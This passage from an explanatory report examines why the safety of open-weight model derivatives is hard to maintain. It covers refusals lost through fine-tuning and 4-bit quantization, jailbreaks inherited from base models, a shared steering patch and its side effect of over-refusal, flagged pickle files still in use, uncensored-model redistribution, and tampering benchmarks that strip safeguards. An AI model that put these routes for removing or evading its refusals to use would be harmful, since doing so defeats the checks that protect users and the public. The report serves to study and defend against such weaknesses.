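Nikkumbh and colleagues also checked the classifier by having three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing whether they came from the original model or the fine-tuned one. Each reader found a rise about 40 to 75 per cent as large as the classifier's. The classifier also flagged Korean answers to harmless questions more often for the fine-tuned model than for the original, by 5.5 percentage points, so it was probably reacting partly to a change of style.

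The maker of a derivative can prevent some of this damage. Nikkumbh and colleagues collected 47 of the original model's refusals and mixed five copies of each into the training data. This reduced the rise in Korean, but the model then refused more harmless requests. The precaution takes little work, but the maker has to know about the problem.

### Quantized copies

A quantized copy has had no new training, and most people would expect it to behave like the original.

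Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format. Eleven were copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of storing weights in 4 bits. Seven of those 11 wrote about as well as the original or better, by an automatic measure, but refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often. Somebody who checked only writing quality would have approved them. Refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in copies that used 4 bits or more in GGUF, a format popular on personal computers, according to a language model acting as judge.

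Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies and found no common direction:

- When the first words of a harmful answer were already in place, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued it more often than the original did, 24.2 per cent of the time instead of 18.0.
- The copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks, 34.8 per cent instead of 45.0. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.
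- The copy of Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

To find out why, Kaya replaced the rounding errors in the first two copies with random errors of the same size. The random errors changed the models' behaviour very little on average. Reversing the real errors reversed the estimated effects, and doubling the real errors made the effects larger. The change in refusals therefore depends on the particular rounding errors in a copy, and two people who quantize the same model with different tools can get different results. None of the 8-bit copies showed a significant change after correction for the number of tests.

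This may explain why the two studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ copy refused 22.7 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's showed no significant change. The studies also used different prompts, mostly direct requests in Kadadekar's refusal test and jailbreaks in Kaya's. Whatever the reason, a good result for the base model, or even for another 4-bit copy, doesn't show that a particular copy is safe.

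Kaya's automated judge undercounted harm, the opposite of the Korean classifier's error. In the first test, it found harm in 21.1 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, whereas Kaya found it in 38.3 per cent of a sample he read without knowing which copy had written each answer. Much of the gap came from answers that hit the length limit just as they were starting to comply. Kadadekar used only language models as judges. Two of them agreed on 89.9 per cent of a large sample, though they could share the same mistakes. Nobody can read the answers of thousands of derivatives, so a wider audit would have to depend on such judges, with human checks in every language and for every kind of copy.

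### Weaknesses that derivatives inherit

A derivative can keep its base model's weaknesses even when it loses some of its defences. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that attacks discovered on a base model worked better on its derivatives than attacks discovered on unrelated models did. This fits the earlier finding that jailbreaks transfer most easily between models that process text in similar ways.

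Being little known therefore protects a derivative less than it seems to. Anyone who studies a popular base learns something about every model made from it, including untested and unpublished ones. Suppose a base has 1,000 derivatives and a new attack works on 400 of them. One discovery by public testers exposes all 400, whatever the testers intended, and each model's maker has to hear about it before responding.

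A derivative that nobody has targeted may still face many attacks developed for its base model. Its maker can test it against every published attack before releasing it. This is much easier than finding new attacks, and it is probably the main way scrutiny of a popular model could help an obscure one.

Such a test would still miss some flaws. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models with the same training can fail on different prompts. A derivative has more in common with its base than two such models have with each other, because it starts from the base's weights, but fine-tuning or rounding those weights can still add weaknesses that the base never had.

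### One repair for many derivatives

Defenders can also use what derivatives share. Han and Takahashi used it to build a safety patch that works on many derivatives of the same base model without further training.

They run harmful and harmless prompts through the safety-trained base and, in each layer, subtract the average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones. The difference defines a direction, and the patch changes the weights so that the layer's output along it becomes 20 per cent stronger, or 40 per cent in the larger models. Finding the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on one older graphics processor. The patch is a small file that people can attach to any derivative of that base and remove again.

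The table shows the average change in each score when Han and Takahashi attached the patch.

| Derivatives | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Average of the four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 1 billion weights (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion (4 models) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion (4 models) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
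| Qwen, 27 billion (4 models) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

In the first group, safety rose from 50.9 to 59.3, higher than the base model's score. The main side effect was that patched models, especially the larger ones, refused more harmless requests. Three of the eight small Llama models, including Vikhr-Instruct, had a lower average across the four scores after patching. Part of this seems avoidable, because when Han and Takahashi used ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, Vikhr-Instruct's average rose by 0.5 points instead of falling by 1.8.

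An earlier repair, RESTA, raised the average of the four scores on the small Llama models by the same 2.3 points. It improved safety less, by 5.9 points, but the models answered slightly more of the harmless requests than before.

The patch's gain in safety depends heavily on which judge scores the answers. Han and Takahashi rescored the same answers with one judge at a time, leaving out two of the eight small Llama models. Safety rose by 12.1 points with one judge and fell by 0.1 points with each of the other two. The majority vote is a reasonable way to combine the judges, but a gain that appears with only one of the three needs confirmation from human readers.

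The patch is also unproven against attacks that adapt to it, because Han and Takahashi tested it only on fixed prompts. Those prompts were new, but they came from the same public tests as the prompts used to find the directions. The patch may therefore do little against the jailbreaks that a derivative inherits from its base model. Han and Takahashi also warn that somebody could reverse the patch to weaken refusals, and they plan to release the files in stages after checking for misuse.

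Still, the patch counts in favour of open weights, because it resembles the fixes that outsiders send to open-source projects. Two outsiders wrote it using public weights, without help from Meta or Alibaba. It can be used even on a derivative whose maker has lost interest, but only if the people who run the model install it.

Even with a shared patch, each derivative still needs testing. The same patch raised one small Llama model's average score by 6.5 points and lowered another's by 2.0, and none of the internal measurements Han and Takahashi took beforehand predicted which models would benefit. For high-risk uses, they recommend testing every derivative with and without the patch before release, which few people are likely to do for an obscure model.

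## Can a flaw in released weights be repaired, and do the bad copies disappear?

Even when a flaw is clearly reported and the developer wants to act, the developer's options depend on whether the flaw is in an open-source library, a chatbot that the developer hosts, or an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

| | Open-source library | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
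| Who can write a repair? | Anyone who understands the code | The developer | Anyone can retrain a copy, but usually only the developer has the original training data |
| Does it remove the flaw? | Usually | Often only in part | Often only in part |
| How does it reach users? | Through automatic updates, or when people install it | The developer changes the model for everybody | Each user has to replace or modify a copy |
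| What happens to the old version? | It still works, but tools can warn people about it | The developer can switch it off | It still works, usually without a warning |

A developer that hosts its model can also protect people without repairing it, by filtering requests, watching for misuse, suspending accounts or going back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The developer of a downloaded model can publish a better version and ask people to switch.

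### Partial repairs and slow delivery

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that openness usually helps defenders more than attackers in ordinary software, but may not do so in highly capable AI. They used Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for judging who gains from a publication. Its factors are what each side could have found out anyway, how well each side can use the information, how many people will work on defences, whether good repairs exist and how hard they are to distribute.

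Software patches are relatively easy to write, usually remove the flaw completely and can reach users through automatic updates. Seger and colleagues give four reasons why repairs to AI models tend to be less complete:

- Researchers don't understand well how advanced models work inside, so they may not find the source of a failure.
- Some faults, such as bias, come from the training data, and removing all of them may be impossible.
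- Preventing misuse may require changes in society as well as in the model.
- Models are partly random, which makes it hard to rule out every bad output, and they can't reliably tell a prompt injection from an ordinary input.

Hosted models have the same four problems, so these problems don't show that releasing the weights makes repairs less complete. They are still good reasons to doubt the comparison between AI and software. Release mainly affects how repairs reach users, because the developer can no longer change the copies people use.

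Even in software, fixes often don't reach users. Seger and colleagues note that software can update automatically, but they also write that people who build on open-source code "more often than not fail to implement patches". Both can be true, because a browser may update itself while a library inside another program stays out of date until that program's developer replaces it. Many users don't know they are running an old version, and sometimes the new one doesn't work with the rest of their software. Seger and colleagues don't say exactly how often patching fails, and a single average would hide large differences, such as the one between the most popular websites and the rest after Heartbleed.

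It is therefore fairer to compare open-weight models with software as people actually maintain it, including unpatched copies. This narrows the gap between the two, but users still have different reasons to update. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update often stops a model from doing something it did before. Seger and colleagues give the example of people using an image generator to make nude art. If a new version refuses to make it, they have a reason to keep the old one, and perhaps to say nothing about its other flaws. Repairs against prompt injection are more like software patches, because they protect the user.

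We don't know how many people keep running an old model after its developer releases a better-defended one. Download counts can't show this, because a copy from last year runs without another download, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can monitor open-weight models centrally. But some users have a practical reason to switch slowly. Nobel and colleagues note that anyone who has modified an open-weight model has to update those changes when the underlying model advances. The maker of a medical chatbot, for example, would have to fine-tune the new base model and test the result again, whereas a programmer can often update a library by changing a version number.

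### Can outsiders send in a fix?

Open-source projects have two main ways to use outsiders' work. In a pull request, somebody proposes a change, and the maintainers can merge it into the version that everyone uses. Intel and AMD maintain the parts of Linux that support their own chips. Outsiders can also start a fork, a separate version that they develop independently. Apple used open-source code this way to build Darwin, the system underneath macOS.

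Nobel and colleagues argue that when a developer releases only a model's weights, outsiders can neither contribute improvements nor make a fully independent copy. They think outsiders need the training data to predict how an improvement will change the model's behaviour before contributing it. Outsiders also need the data to retrain the model from scratch or change its basic design, which fine-tuning a copy can't replace. A company that finds a deep flaw in Llama may therefore have to ask Meta to fix it, much as it would with a closed model.

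Nobel and colleagues go too far in calling such contributions impossible. An outsider can test a change without being able to explain why it works, and the reusable safety patch for Llama and Qwen derivatives is one example. But the patch helped some models and harmed others in ways its makers couldn't predict, which supports the rest of Nobel and colleagues' argument.

Repairs to a model are also harder to combine than repairs to ordinary software. If one programmer fixes a login page and another fixes file uploads, a maintainer can usually accept both changes. But two people who fine-tune a model against different jailbreaks may change many of the same weights, and combining their versions could weaken both repairs. Their training examples would probably be more useful to a developer, who can add them to the training data for the next version.

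### What supporters of openness can reply

Supporters can accept most of this and still argue that wider testing makes up for it. Nobel and colleagues, summarising the supporters' case, add that the companies behind closed models often keep test findings private, so the public has to take their word that the models are safe.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma write in *Untangling AI Openness* that Linus's law "applies with equal force" to AI. They imagine a self-driving car that hits a woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators could check whether the training data included enough people like her, whether the model gave pedestrians too little weight in poor light, and whether the car detected her at all. But this example supports much broader openness than most developers offer. An ordinary open-weight release would include the weights but not the training data or the car's logs.

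The same article accepts that nobody can recall released weights, that people can keep copying any flaw in them, and that there is no practical way to alert every well-meaning user. It quotes a similar concession from Kapoor and colleagues, who have defended open models.

People who run their own copy of an open-weight model don't have to wait for the developer to respond to a flaw. A company that learns of a jailbreak can add a filter the same day, change the instructions it gives the model or fine-tune the model. A customer of a hosted model can add filters too, but can't change the model without the developer's permission. This helps companies with skilled staff, but not users who never hear about the flaw or the victims of someone who wants to exploit it.

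More testing also makes a model safer only if repairs follow, and OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b ended without any that the public knows of.

### Known to be unsafe and still in use

Malicious code in model files should be one of the easier problems to clear up. Scanners can search for it automatically, their warnings are public, and Safetensors is a safer file format. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) investigated whether people stop using a model after a scanner flags it.

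The researchers started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. Many of the warnings concerned pickle, a Python file format that can run a program on the user's computer when the file loads. Other models had unsafe operations or a backdoor built into the structure of the network. The researchers then searched public code on GitHub for the models' names and searched Hugging Face for derivatives and applications.

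GitHub projects still referred to 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22.1 per cent. The table compares the whole set with one popular model, a classifier that labels text as positive or negative in tone.

| | All flagged models | The text classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub projects that refer to them | 5,040 | 449 |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 419 | 24 |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 1,239 | 82 |

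Protect AI publicly flagged the classifier because its pickle file could run code on the user's computer, but the model is still widely used. People have downloaded it more than 655,000 times. The projects that refer to it include well-established ones, and five publish ready-to-run software packages that contain it.

A flag doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Scanners make mistakes, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report an actual attack through the classifier. A model's name can also appear in a program that never loads it. The flagged model with the most references appears in 350 of the 5,040 projects, and Hugging Face made it for testing software.

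To better gauge the danger, Nguyen and colleagues examined how programs loaded some of the flagged models. They identified 554 places where a program could load a model in a way relevant to that model's warning. In 553 of them, the program lacked the protection it needed. About half of these used a loading function that had no such protection, and most of the others left out or switched off one that was available. None of the recurring code patterns they extracted checked where a model came from or whether somebody had altered it.

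This is stronger evidence than a list of names, but the researchers read the programs without running them. Some of the code may never run, and a missing setting may be dangerous only with certain versions of the loading software. However, the search left out private code and programs that assemble a model's name as they run, so the true number of users is probably higher than the study shows.

Only four of the classifier's 24 derivatives had moved to Safetensors, which gives a rough idea of how quickly a safer format spreads. The other 20 don't necessarily contain malicious code, since fine-tuning normally produces a new file instead of copying everything in the old one. But their users still have to load a type of file that can run code. Scanners had not checked most of the derivatives, so the lack of a warning is weak evidence that they are safe.

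Conventional software has better warning systems. Tools such as npm audit and Dependabot check a project's libraries against lists of known vulnerabilities and alert its developers. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for AI models. A warning on a model's Hugging Face page doesn't appear in the program that loads the model, and a developer who added the model two years ago has little reason to revisit the page.

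This part of the problem looks fixable because many programs download models through the same few functions, so a warning built into those functions could reach many developers. It would help most with malicious files, because a developer can switch to a clean file with the same weights. A warning about a jailbreak would be less useful until the developer had a better-defended model to switch to.

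### Copies that nobody wants to repair

People who choose an uncensored model don't want refusals, so they would see a repair as damage. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces these models from their makers to their users. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, the company found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original.

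Most makers don't produce the copies themselves. At least 1,055 accounts published originals and at least 1,011 published copies, but only 24 per cent of the makers did both. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the copies. One of them takes requests from the public, and another converts many models of every kind, of which only 6 per cent are uncensored.

Deleting an original therefore doesn't remove the model, because copies remain under other accounts, on other sites and on private computers. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three busiest accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs reports that other copies of those models remain elsewhere but doesn't give a number.

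Half the copies come from three accounts, so Hugging Face could probably reduce the supply for a while by removing all three. 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the system. But compressing a model is routine, and other accounts could take over. Some of these accounts also convert many ordinary models, so removing them would inconvenience many people who don't want uncensored ones.

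Most uncensored models are modified versions of popular base models. According to 10a Labs, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families each account for roughly 30 per cent of the uncensored repositories. The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of Qwen, and has since been between 43 and 51 per cent.

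This doesn't show that popular models attract more than their share of such work. Lambert and Brand found that 69 per cent of all new derivatives in February 2026 came from Qwen, well above all Chinese models' combined share of new uncensored repositories. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted models differently, but it suggests that people uncensor Qwen models mostly because they modify Qwen models for all kinds of purposes.

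Uncensoring has also become easier. Makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after the release of a tool that automated the work. But the number of applications had started to rise several months earlier, when uncensored models became easier to install. Application developers seem to care more about convenience than about having thousands of models to choose from.

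10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The other 75 per cent could have legitimate or harmful uses, and the largest group was general chatbots.

All these figures depend on one AI classifier's judgements of the repositories, and no person checked those judgements. The classifier rejected about 30 per cent of the search results as irrelevant, but nobody measured how often it wrongly kept or rejected a repository. 10a Labs also counted repositories, so it may have counted the same weights more than once. Earlier research it cites found that uncensored models complied with 74 per cent of unsafe requests, so the label doesn't mean a model answers every request.

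### Safeguards that are meant to survive tampering

Nobody can repair an uncensored copy against its owner's wishes, so a developer who wants to prevent such copies has to act before releasing the weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. Those that try to protect a model's refusals have done badly in independent tests.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had strengthened. They tried nine kinds of tampering and searched 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied.

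Hossain and colleagues counted a tampered model only if its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning had dropped by no more than 10 per cent. Without this limit, some models would have looked dangerous because they no longer refused, even though they had lost much of the ability to give useful answers. Even with the limit, all 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The researchers reported the worst result for each model, so an attacker who tried only one method might do less damage, but attackers can try many methods and keep the one that works.

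Inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. This outside scrutiny has been useful because it stopped developers from relying on defences that don't work, but it hasn't yet led to a defence that protects refusals for long.

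Another approach, called unlearning, is to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that these methods have tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In some cases, the knowledge came back after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Developers have had more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. For example, they can filter texts about biological weapons out of the data for the first round of training. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) describes a project in which this filtering made a model about ten times as resistant to harmful fine-tuning as earlier methods applied after training did. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

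In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical texts, which stood in for dangerous ones, out of a model's training data. They also repeatedly adjusted the model during its first round of training to make it worse at predicting such texts. They then measured how much medical text they had to fine-tune the model on before it could predict unseen medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. With 1 billion weights, the model needed more than 20 times as much as one that had only had its data filtered.

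This is a large gain, but on a small model. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the texts it was supposed to learn from. This trade-off improved as the models got bigger, which is encouraging, but the largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many weights as those tested.

Filtering also has limits that more computing won't necessarily overcome. It seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for simpler tendencies such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Some harmful knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge, since attacking a computer system takes largely the same skills as defending it. A filtered model can also look things up. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answers. OpenAI's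 researchers tested one form of filtering on gpt-oss, and it didn't work.

Even if a model becomes much more resistant, attacking it may not cost much. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that made a $50 attack 20 times as expensive would raise its price to $1,000. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has established how much it would slow an attacker. One person who pays for the attack can also share the resulting model, and the accounts that 10a Labs studied could copy it within days.

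Developers can at least measure this cost before release. If they find that a few dollars' worth of training makes a model dangerous, they can still change the model or hold back the weights. But Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

A developer can also release the model in stages. One method is to publish some of the model's layers and keep the rest on the developer's own servers, where it could repair them for everyone or switch them off. But users would depend on those servers, responses would be slower, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing layers.

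Other proposals would lock a model to particular hardware or encrypt it so that it runs only with the developer's help. Both would give the developer some control over copies but would stop users from running the model independently, which is the main reason to download one. Neither is ready for the largest models. The encryption methods that Casper and colleagues reviewed could handle models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.
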